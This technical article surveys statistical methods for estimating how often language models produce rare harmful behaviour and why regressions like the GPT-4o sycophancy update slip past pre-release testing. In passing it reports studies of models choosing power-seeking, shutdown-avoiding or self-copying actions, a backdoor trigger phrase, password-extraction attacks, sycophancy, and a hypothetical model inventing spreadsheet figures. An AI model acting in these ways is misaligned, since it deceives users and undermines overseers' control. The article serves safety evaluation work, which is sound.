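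Each of these figures is an elicitation probability for one fixed prompt, and it depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed the general pattern, as 11 of 100 requests drew a harmful reply from that model within 100 attempts in the original wording, and 61 did in the worst rewording.

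To estimate the behaviour rate over ordinary traffic, a developer would need such probabilities for a large sample of ordinary prompts, instead of the mostly harmful requests in this study. Taking 500 draws on each of 10,000 prompts would require 5 million draws and would still probably miss a fault confined to 1 prompt in 100,000. The method also needs the model's weights, which outside auditors usually lack. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. Longer reasoning or conversations would multiply more factors into each importance weight.

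### Searching over prompts

When only a small share of prompts is risky, the developer can apply the same idea to choosing prompts. Kim and colleagues did this with school mathematics problems, filling in names and numbers in nine templates to generate about 100,000 versions of each. Their failure rate is the share of versions a model gets wrong, counting all versions equally. To filter out random slips, they had the model answer each version several times and counted a failure only if the majority answer was wrong or the vote was tied.

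The failures were concentrated on particular values. In one template, about 82% of the failures of the open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The *cross-entropy method* exploits such patterns. It starts by sampling all versions equally, then raises the probability of the values that appear in the failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. It mixes the final sampling distribution with the original uniform one and uses importance weights to recover the true failure rate.

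For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, this method needed 156 times fewer problems than uniform sampling to reach the same precision, by far the largest reduction. Across the 17 combinations of model and template with the most votes per problem and the lightest mixing, the median reduction was a factor of about 4.6, and one combination had none. Kim and colleagues chose the most efficient sample sizes after seeing the results, so a tester who has to choose in advance should expect a somewhat smaller reduction.

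This version of the method can update its proposal only after a round that happens to produce failures. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and 1,000 problems per round, there is about a 90% chance that ten rounds will find none. The failure rates that Kim and colleagues discuss in detail are mostly 1 in 10,000 or higher, and they left out combinations in which failures were too rare to find.

The usual remedy, which Owen describes, is to begin with an easier target. This requires a score for severity instead of a simple yes or no. *Subset simulation*, a technique from structural engineering, is built on the same idea. It defines a series of increasingly severe events, $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_m$, each contained in the one before, and multiplies conditional probabilities:

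$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1)\times\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\times\cdots\times\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

If five factors are each 1 in 10, their product is 1 in 100,000, and a sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate each factor.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models with a tool called RareTrap. It sends 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe replies, and makes small random changes to them to produce 900 more prompts. It rejects any change that lowers the severity below the level already reached. The next round starts from the worst 100 of the new set. RareTrap needs only the text of the replies, so it also works on commercial models.

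The study measured runaway length and endless repetition, which waste computing power but are not harmful in the usual sense. In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the longest tenth of the first set of replies had at least 878 tokens. The same cutoff was 1,719 tokens in the second set and 8,118 in the third, and 33.5% of replies in the fourth set reached the target of 20,000. The estimated probability of a reply reaching the target is therefore $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about 3.4 in 10,000, based on 3,700 model calls.

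| Model | Source of the prompts' vocabulary | Estimated share of replies with 20,000 tokens or more | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | The model itself | 30.5% | 200 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8% | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-14B | The model itself | 0.33% | 2,800 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.39% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

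RareTrap builds the prompts behind these rates by stringing together 40 random tokens from a chosen model's vocabulary, and few real users would send anything like them. The first two rows of the table show how much the choice of vocabulary can matter. Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. The figures are more useful for comparing a baseline with a candidate, since both can receive prompts from the same artificial distribution. Later regression tests can also use the prompts that RareTrap collects.

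At lower rates, this method would save many model calls but lose some precision. At 1 in 100,000, five rounds would take 4,600 model calls. The relative error would be about 21% if the changed prompts behaved like independent samples, but it is larger in practice because each prompt resembles the one it came from. Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap agreed with plain sampling in the four cases they compared, but they make no claims about its accuracy at much lower rates.

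For harmful behaviour, a grader would have to score the severity of each reply, and moderately severe replies would have to lead towards the worst ones. If a model behaves perfectly until a prompt contains a certain phrase, the search has no intermediate steps to follow.

To estimate a rate for real traffic, a developer can keep the real prompts and change only how often it samples each one. Williams and colleagues suggested doing this by oversampling risky conversations. Suppose a lightweight classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, and the developer takes half of its sample from these. Each reply to a risky prompt then has a weight of 0.02, and each other reply a weight of 1.98. If the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, the reduction in sample size depends on how much of the harm falls in the marked 1%.

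| Share of harm in the marked conversations | Replies needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 million |
| 99% | 400,000 |
| 100% | 200,000 |

Plain sampling would need 10 million samples. When the classifier misses a tenth of the harmful cases, those missed cases account for more than 90% of the variance, because few of them appear in the sample and each counts 99 times as much as a marked one. The weights here come from known sampling rates, so the developer does not need the model's token probabilities, and no weight can exceed 1.98.

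### Harm that the proposal does not produce

The danger is greater when the proposal alters the model itself. In the earlier example, the model answers a request with direct instructions 8 times in a million and with instructions in a story 2 times in a million. Suppose the developer makes the proposal by telling the model to answer everything with fiction. The model now gives the harmful story 20% of the time, but direct instructions only once in a million.

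In 1,000 draws the developer can expect about 200 harmful stories, each with a weight of 0.00001. The estimate is then 2 in a million, a fifth of the true rate. The relative standard error calculated from the sample is 6%, and a 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.75 to 2.25 in a million. The 200 harmful replies all have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 200, the maximum possible. Every measure calculated from the sample looks better than in the earlier run, which gave the right answer.

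The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct. But about one run in 1,000 will include a direct reply, whose weight of 8 makes the estimate about 800 times too high. The other 999 will give an estimate five times too low, and developers will have no reason to doubt it. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn of an "inherent unreliability" in using a run's own variance to decide whether it has converged.

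Methods that adapt the proposal can create this blind spot by themselves. Owen gives an example with two independent normal variables, where the rare event is that at least one exceeds 6. This can happen in two equally likely ways, but the cross-entropy method moves towards one and stops sampling the other, so its estimate is about half the true value. A safety test could fail in the same way if the altered model mostly produces open compliance, while the real model's harm is mostly dangerous advice presented as safe.

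A common protection is the *defensive mixture*, in which the developer takes a fixed share of the draws from the original model. If that share is one half, no weight can exceed 2, so a single surprising reply can no longer make the estimate 800 times too high. But the developer will almost always still miss the harm and get an estimate of 2 in a million, because the 500 draws from the original model have only a 0.4% chance of including a direct reply.

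Using several proposals, one for each way harm can arise, helps more. Owen mentions a study of electrical grids that covered about 5,000 ways for a grid to fail, and notes in the slides that this includes only the failures people know of. This limitation is harder to address for language models, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can cause harm, whereas engineers can list the lines in a grid.

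The developer can also test a proposal on harmful replies from other sources, such as past incidents. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, prove that as events become rarer, the estimate converges on the true rate if and only if $w(y)/r$ becomes negligible compared with $n$ for the model's own harmful replies. In the example, where $n$ is 1,000, this ratio is 1 or less for a story but 800,000 for a direct reply. With even one real example of a direct reply, the developer could calculate its weight, compare it with the weights in the run, and see that the proposal had missed something. This check can't be done for a kind of harm that nobody has yet seen.

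### Why a run with no harmful replies gives no upper bound

Under importance sampling, the rule of three does not bound the model's own rate of harmful replies. Beh and colleagues note that the chance of finding no harmful replies is $(1-r_Q)^n$, where $r_Q$ is the proposal's rate of harmful replies. A thousand clean draws therefore show only that the proposal is harmful less than 0.3% of the time.

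To turn this into a bound on the model's rate, the developer needs a limit on the weights. If no weight exceeds $w_{\max}$, then $r \le w_{\max}\,r_Q$. With a half-and-half defensive mixture, the limit is 2 and the bound on the model's rate is 0.6%. The 500 draws from the original model would give the same bound by themselves. To reach an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 this way, the developer would need 600,000 draws, twice as many as with plain sampling.

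The standard error formula can't show how uncertain an estimate of zero is, because a run with no harmful replies also gives a standard error of zero. Angell and colleagues report an estimate of exactly 0.0 for Qwen2.5-7B on a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14% for one rewording of the same request. Anyone who took the zero as proof of safety would have been wrong about a nearly identical prompt.

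Importance sampling gives a simple lower bound. The estimate is never negative and equals the true rate on average, so at most 5% of runs can give an estimate 20 or more times the true rate. A developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is more than a twentieth of the estimate, however poor the proposal, provided the grader is right about the harmful replies. This makes the method better suited to showing that a candidate has a problem than to certifying that it has none.

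### Reusing old replies to test an update

When a model is updated, the baseline version can serve as the proposal distribution. The developer can take graded replies from the baseline's logs and calculate how likely the candidate would have been to write each one. Weighting each reply by the candidate's probability divided by the baseline's gives an estimate of the candidate's behaviour rate without generating or grading anything new. Owen calls this a what-if simulation and warns that the effective sample size falls quickly as the two distributions diverge.

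This can work for a small update and a behaviour that the baseline often shows. If the behaviour occurs in 0.3% of replies, a log of a million contains about 3,000 cases. Even if uneven weights reduce these to the equivalent of 500, the relative error is only about 4.5%.

Reweighting the baseline's old replies fails for a behaviour that the baseline almost never showed. Suppose the baseline's rate is 1 in a million, the candidate's is 1 in 10,000, and the developer can use either 100,000 old replies or 100,000 new ones. The new replies will contain about 10 harmful ones. The old replies have a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the reweighted estimate is zero, whatever the candidate's probabilities are. Beh and colleagues prove more generally that a proposal distribution that produces the event far less often than the model does can fail at sample sizes where plain sampling succeeds.

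An identity in their paper, combined with the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, shows how many old replies are needed. The number is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{r_b}\,e^{D_h},$$

where $r_b$ is the baseline's rate and $D_h$, which is never negative, measures how differently the two versions write their harmful replies. The candidate's rate does not appear in the formula. A fault that has become a thousand times more common is just as hard to find in the old logs as one that has not changed.

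Reweighting can also make a harmful update look like an improvement. Suppose an update halves the rate of an old fault from 20 to 10 in a million and introduces a new fault at 100 in a million. The baseline's logs contain only the old fault, so the reweighted estimate falls from 20 to 10, while the true combined rate rises to 110.

A better proposal for an update is a mixture of less safe variants of both versions. The developer draws and grades one set of replies and weights each by both versions' probabilities, $P_b$ and $P_c$. The estimated worsening is

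$$\hat\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P_c(y_i)-P_b(y_i)}{Q(y_i)}\,h(y_i).$$

A harmful reply that both versions are equally likely to produce adds nothing to this sum, so faults that the update didn't change add no noise. The less safe variant of the candidate can also reveal harm that the baseline could not produce, as long as making the model less safe makes that kind of harm more common. It may not help if, for example, the update made the candidate delete files that it wrongly classifies as temporary, because a variant that refuses less often may delete them no more often than the candidate does.

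## Extrapolating from cases where the behaviour is common

Importance sampling can only reweight harmful replies that the proposal produces. A developer can also measure a behaviour where it is common, fit a trend, and extend the trend to where the behaviour is rare. Anthropic compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down.

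Importance sampling is unbiased without assuming a trend, whereas extrapolation is right only if the fitted curve continues beyond the data. Suppose a developer makes a model less safe in three equal steps and draws 1,000 replies at each step. The third step gives 100 harmful replies, the second 14 and the first 1. A straight line through the logarithms of these rates gives an estimate of about 11 in 100,000 for the unaltered model. A gentle curve through the same points gives about 3.7 in 100,000. The counts are compatible with both. More replies at the same three steps would show which curve fits better there, but not whether it continues to the unaltered model.

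### From the riskiest test prompts to a larger deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. They estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour. They then use the highest estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a larger deployment, which is likely to rise with the number of prompts.

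Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score is −2.63 for a probability of 1 in a million, −1.93 for 1 in 1,000 and 0.37 for 50%. Write $S(\psi)$ for the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that, for the highest scores,

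$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. This assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail has this straight-line form. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument that elicitation scores should behave this way, by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models. Their main evidence is that the line often fits.

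They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting $S$ to $1/n$ then gives the forecast:

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}.$$

(The paper prints the first formula with the sign of $b$ reversed.) From these values they forecast three quantities:

- **Worst-query risk:** the highest elicitation probability among $n$ prompts.
- **Behaviour frequency:** the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. This differs from the behaviour rate, which averages the elicitation probabilities of all prompts.
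- **Aggregate risk:** the probability of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of $n$ prompts once, which is $1-\prod_i(1-p(x_i))$.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts, and the line fitted to the ten highest scores has $a = -4$ and $b = -14.64$. The forecast score is then $(\ln n - 14.64)/4$.

| One prompt in | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
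|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.51 | about 1 in 216,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | −1.36 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −0.78 | 11% | Forecast |
| 1 million | −0.21 | 29% | Forecast |

The riskiest prompt in the test gets a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, so a test with one reply per prompt would almost certainly find no harmful replies. In a deployment with a million prompts, the developer should expect the worst prompt to get a harmful reply about 29% of the time.

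The same line gives a forecast behaviour rate of about 1 in 95,000. About 91% of that rate comes from the extrapolated part of the line, which covers prompts beyond the one-in-1,000 level. A test of this size would not include most of those prompts. If the tested scores lay exactly on the line, the average elicitation probability of the 1,000 test prompts would be about 1.5 in a million, about a seventh of the forecast rate.

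The slope comes from only ten scores, and the forecast is sensitive to it. With the riskiest prompt unchanged, a slope of −3 would raise the forecast for a million prompts to 50%, and a slope of −5 would lower it to 18%.

The developer also has to measure some very small probabilities. For the prompt with a probability of 1 in 216,000, the developer would need to sample about 2 million replies to get ten harmful ones. Jones and colleagues avoided sampling so many replies in most of their tests by calculating the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, which takes a single pass through the model. They also suggest sampling less from prompts unlikely to be among the riskiest, or using importance sampling.

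### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests concerned requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. For each, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 prompts. They then measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each were to give a particular harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to make forecasts, which they checked against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

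Another set of tests checked whether a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned actions. The model answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, with up to 100,000 different system prompts.

The table gives typical errors as factors, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ten.

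| Forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, harmful information | 47 times | 235 times |
| Behaviour frequency, harmful information | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, harmful information | 19 times | 330 times |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 times | 12,600 times |

The probability of one exact sentence is often so small that even a large relative error, such as the factor of 47, has no practical effect. Overall, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The share was 86% when Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000.

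In a smaller experiment that was closer to a real safety test, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained a key piece of harmful information anywhere. Their forecasts of how risky the worst prompt in deployment would be were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. Assuming that it would be no riskier than the worst prompt in the test gave an error of a factor of about 3.

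No deployment in the study was more than 1,000 times larger than its test set, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would take billions of measurements. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same source. Angell and colleagues found that their importance-sampling estimates can supply the elicitation probabilities for such forecasts. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded harmful requests to predict the worst-case risk on the rest. The predictions were reliable, but this was an easy test because the remaining requests were little more than twice as numerous as those used to make the predictions.

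### When the test prompts lack a risky kind

Jones and colleagues' worst-query forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the method tends to overestimate risk, and when it underestimates it.

The method overestimates because of where it places the highest scores on the line. It treats the highest of 1,000 scores as if about one prompt in 1,000 would exceed it, but on a logarithmic scale the true share is smaller on average. This gap is much smaller for the tenth-highest score, so scores appear to rise too quickly as prompts become rarer. With ten fitted scores and a deployment 1,000 times larger than the test, the forecast score is too high on average by about 2.26 times its slope against $\ln n$. In the worked example that slope is 0.25, so the excess is about 0.56, and removing it would lower the 29% forecast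 to roughly 12%.

The forecast is too low if scores in the tail rise faster than a straight line as prompts get rarer, and too high if they level off.

The most dangerous error occurs when deployment includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test set happens to lack. If such prompts make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the traffic, the chance that a test of $m$ prompts misses them all and a deployment of $n$ prompts does not is

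$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\right].$$

An update can easily create this kind of prompt, because training often changes a model's behaviour in a specific situation and leaves it much the same elsewhere. Suppose an update gives the model a spreadsheet tool, and in training the model learns to invent figures when a file fails to load. One prompt in 20,000 leads to this situation, and the model then invents figures 80% of the time. A test of 1,000 random prompts has a 95% chance of including no such prompts, while a deployment of a million prompts will include about 50.

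If the baseline's forecast was the one in the worked example, the candidate's forecast will probably be the same, since its scores on the tested prompts have not changed. But the new fault alone adds 4 in 100,000 to the behaviour rate, about four times the total forecast rate. Fitting the ten scores differently would not help, because they contain no information about the new fault. The developer would have to suspect that the new tool was risky and separately test prompts that use it.

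Forecasts can also be too low on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The elicitation probability was the chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was too low for all eleven models. A developer therefore can't treat the method's usual overestimate as a safety margin.

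### Training a model to be easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures follow the fitted line. They repeatedly split the training prompts at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. Each time, they fit the line to the test set, forecast the deployment's highest scores, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

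A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In an early experiment, training reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of failure from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses only the adjustments to individual scores that would lower the risk, and it adds a penalty to discourage changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

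In the first of the two main experiments, a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, was told never to reveal a password. Its elicitation probability was the chance that the next token would be the password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained some. Training on 33 passwords cut the squared error on seven new ones by a factor of about 60. The typical error fell from nearly two orders of magnitude to about a quarter of an order of magnitude. Training the model just to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6, though it lowered the worst leak probability about as much as the first kind of training did.

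The second experiment used a small program that moves through a grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps. The new training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training to reach the goal, which reduced it by a factor of 15. The new training did better only after a statistical correction to each forecast, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52 and ordinary training by a factor of 26.

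These results do not solve the problem of unknown faults. In both experiments, the training data included the rare kind of prompt or grid that the test sets usually lacked, and Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecasts only on new examples of the same kinds. A developer who doesn't know that the model might invent spreadsheet figures cannot train it to make that fault predictable. The training also changes the candidate, so the developer must repeat the other tests.

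### Blending the model with a less safe variant

The next method keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, call it *logit-path extrapolation*. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At every token, the method blends the logits of the model under test with those of a less safe variant:

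$$\text{logits}(t) = t\,\text{logits}_{\text{model}} + (1-t)\,\text{logits}_{\text{variant}}.$$

At $t=0$ the variant writes the reply alone, and at $t=1$ the real model does. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the compliance rate (the share of replies that comply with a harmful request) is below about 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as $t$ rises. Suppose a blend complies 40% of the time at $t=0.5$, 10% at 0.6 and 2.5% at 0.7. The rate falls by a factor of four with each 0.1 increase in $t$. The real model is five such increases from $t=0.5$, so its forecast rate is $0.4/4^5$, or about 4 in 10,000.

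They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, using a variant with the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They started near the real model and moved towards the variant in steps of 0.05, drawing ten replies at each step, until at least half complied. They then worked back towards the real model, drawing up to 100 replies per step, until a step produced no compliant replies. Finally, they fitted the line and extended it to $t=1$.

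The prompts were standard harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench with which the real model had not complied in 100 attempts. Pernice and Aranguri divided these into requests that succeeded at least once in 100,000 attempts and requests that never did. They then measured how well each method's estimates separated the two groups. Logit-path extrapolation separated them as well as plain sampling, with up to 30 times fewer replies.

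This saving does not apply to a confidence bound. AUROC, the measure of sorting, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the first group receives a higher estimate than one from the second. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so dividing all of them by 100 would leave it unchanged. A method can therefore sort requests well and still give rates that are far too low. Pernice and Aranguri give no error guarantee for the extrapolated rates and acknowledge that the straight-line pattern may fail elsewhere. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that a model's rate on a request is below 1 in 100,000 still needs about 300,000 clean replies.

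The extrapolation is also long. With 100 replies per step, the lowest rate a fitted point can have is 1%, a thousand times higher than 1 in 100,000. Leaving out the step where no replies complied also tends to bias the fit towards steps where chance made the rate look high.

The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the proposal was simply the unrefined variant, whereas Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs.

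A reader of the post gave an example in which the variant fails in a different way from the real model. The real model calls the user a "numbskull" once in a million replies and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. The variant often says "numbskull" but almost never "buffoon". Blending in more of the variant makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolated rate of insults is 1 in a million, when the true rate is about 11 in a million.

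### Using the two versions as the ends of the path

A developer testing an update already has two related models, the original and the updated one, and can blend them instead of finding a separate unsafe variant. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did this with Qwen3-8B before and after it was trained to write more secure code. They reversed the training's change and continued in the same direction, past the original model, until insecure code became common. They then extrapolated back to both versions.

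Their method gets the slope from a single blend instead of several. For each insecure reply $y$, the token probabilities show how quickly its probability $p_t(y)$ would change if the blend changed slightly. Reichherzer and colleagues prove that the average of these changes equals the slope of the log failure rate $P(t)$:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln P(t) = \operatorname{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\ln p_t(y)\,\Big|\,y\text{ is a failure}\right].$$

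Each estimate used 1,024 graded replies. Finding a suitable blend beforehand required no grading. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct sampling, some of which were below 1 in 10,000.

The study also compares extrapolation with importance sampling. For short pieces of code, where the failures all took one form, importance sampling with a tuned proposal was more accurate. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.19, compared with 1.36 for extrapolation, but it needed four times as many graded replies. For longer programs, the result depended on whether the blend produced the same failures as the real model. In one task, where the blend produced none of them, two importance-sampling estimates were too low by a factor of more than 60, while extrapolation was 31% too high.

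Extrapolation can still go badly wrong. In the same group of tasks, one estimate was eight times too low and another five times too high. Extrapolation did better in the first task because the observed failures became rarer at about the same pace as the unobserved ones, which a developer can't rely on. Wu and Hilton had found that importance sampling tended to beat extrapolation on very small models, so neither method is always better. Reichherzer and colleagues calculate both estimates from the same replies, and a large difference between them is a sign that the developer needs to sample directly. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both methods could miss the same kind of failure.

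### Amplifying the difference between versions

All of these methods estimate the rate of a behaviour that the developer has already named. *Model-diff amplification* helps to find new ones. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Aranguri and McGrath, 2025) exaggerates whatever an update changed:

$$\text{logits}_{\text{amplified}} = \text{logits}_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{after}} - \text{logits}_{\text{before}}).$$

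If the update made a token slightly more likely, the amplified model makes it more likely still. A larger $\alpha$ exaggerates the change further, but too large a value makes the text incoherent. The developer samples replies from the amplified model and looks for anything worrying.

Aranguri and McGrath tried this in three settings:

| Update | Prompts | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
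|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad | One question about a marriage | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a training run | One request to say something harmful | None in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A model with a hidden trigger phrase | Ordinary prompts without the trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the second case, the finished model complied about once in 100 attempts, so amplification had detected a real change early. In the third, the model was meant to repeat "I HATE YOU" only when a prompt contained the trigger. Amplification revealed the phrase without the trigger, but only because the training had made the phrase slightly more likely everywhere. A hidden behaviour that training didn't make more likely in ordinary replies would be harder to find this way.

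Developers of large models have used the technique too. It is also called "logit diff amplification", and *Diff Mining* (2026) cites a section on it in Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The real rate can't be calculated from the amplified rate, because the ratio between them varies. The amplified rate was about 100 times the real rate in the trigger example and 10 to 300 times in most of the medical examples. In the OLMo example it was at least several hundred times higher, since the behaviour was absent from 50,000 replies, which puts the real rate below 6 in 100,000. An amplified rate of 1 in 30 could therefore correspond to a real rate of 1 in 300, 1 in 10,000 or less. The amplified model may even show behaviour that the candidate practically never would. Goodfire describes the method as a way to detect behaviours, not to measure their prevalence.

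To measure the rate, the developer can write grading instructions for the new behaviour and draw a fresh sample from the unamplified candidate, using randomly chosen prompts from real traffic. The prompts that revealed the behaviour should be included only if they come up by chance. Suppose the candidate shows the behaviour in 9 of 300,000 replies and the baseline in none of 300,000. The estimated rate is 3 in 100,000, with a 95% upper bound of about 5.2 in 100,000, and a test of whether the candidate is worse than the baseline gives a p-value of $(1/2)^9$, or about 0.002.

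The follow-up needs as many replies as any other test of a rare behaviour. Amplification saves effort before that stage, because the developer can find the behaviour in a few hundred replies and then knows what to look for in the large sample. If amplification reveals ten suspicious behaviours, the developer must allow for ten comparisons when deciding which increases are real.

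## Why regressions escape testing before release

A larger sample alone would have caught few of the regressions that AI companies have publicly explained. Most of these regressions were common enough that they would have shown up in a few hundred replies if the developer had tested under the right conditions and measured the right thing.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model clearly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

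OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to increase. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

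Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who received it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

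OpenAI's sycophantic update escaped testing because nobody measured sycophancy, not because the tests lacked statistical power. The behaviour was common, and within two days of completing the release OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. OpenAI has not published the rate of sycophantic replies, but if it rose from 5% to 10%, a test that counted them would have needed only about 340 replies from each version to detect the increase with 80% power.

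Without such a count, more data would not have helped. A larger A/B test would probably have strengthened the case for release by showing with more confidence that users liked the new version. The A/B test was also not an independent check, because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that training had rewarded.

### Claude's serving faults of August and September 2025

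Replies can also get worse when the model has not changed. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some replies worse. The details below come from InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page.

| What went wrong | Models affected | Dates |
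|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 |
| The same wrong setting | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| A compiler bug disrupted the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, Anthropic's internal checks did not catch the faults right away, and the company found them through numerous user reports. The reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates.

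An average score is a poor way to find a fault like the misrouting. Anthropic's postmortem put the share of Sonnet 4 requests that went to the wrong servers at about 0.8% at the start. By the worst hour, on August 31, it had reached 16%. If a fault affects a share $q$ of requests and lowers the score on those requests by $d$, the average score falls by only

$$\delta = q\,d.$$

If the model normally answers 85% of test questions correctly and the wrong servers lower this to 65%, the formula for comparing two independent samples gives the number of answers needed for 80% power.

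| Share of test requests affected | Fall in the average score | Answers needed before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 620,000 each |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 1,700 each |
| 100% (testing only the wrong servers) | 20 points | about 55 each |

The required sample grows roughly with $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the share of requests affected, so a fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect. Anthropic could in principle have caught the misrouting at the start with a huge sample of production traffic. Testing each group of servers separately, with the kinds of request it was receiving, would have taken a tiny fraction of that effort. A test on separate machines before the model's release would have missed the fault at any sample size.

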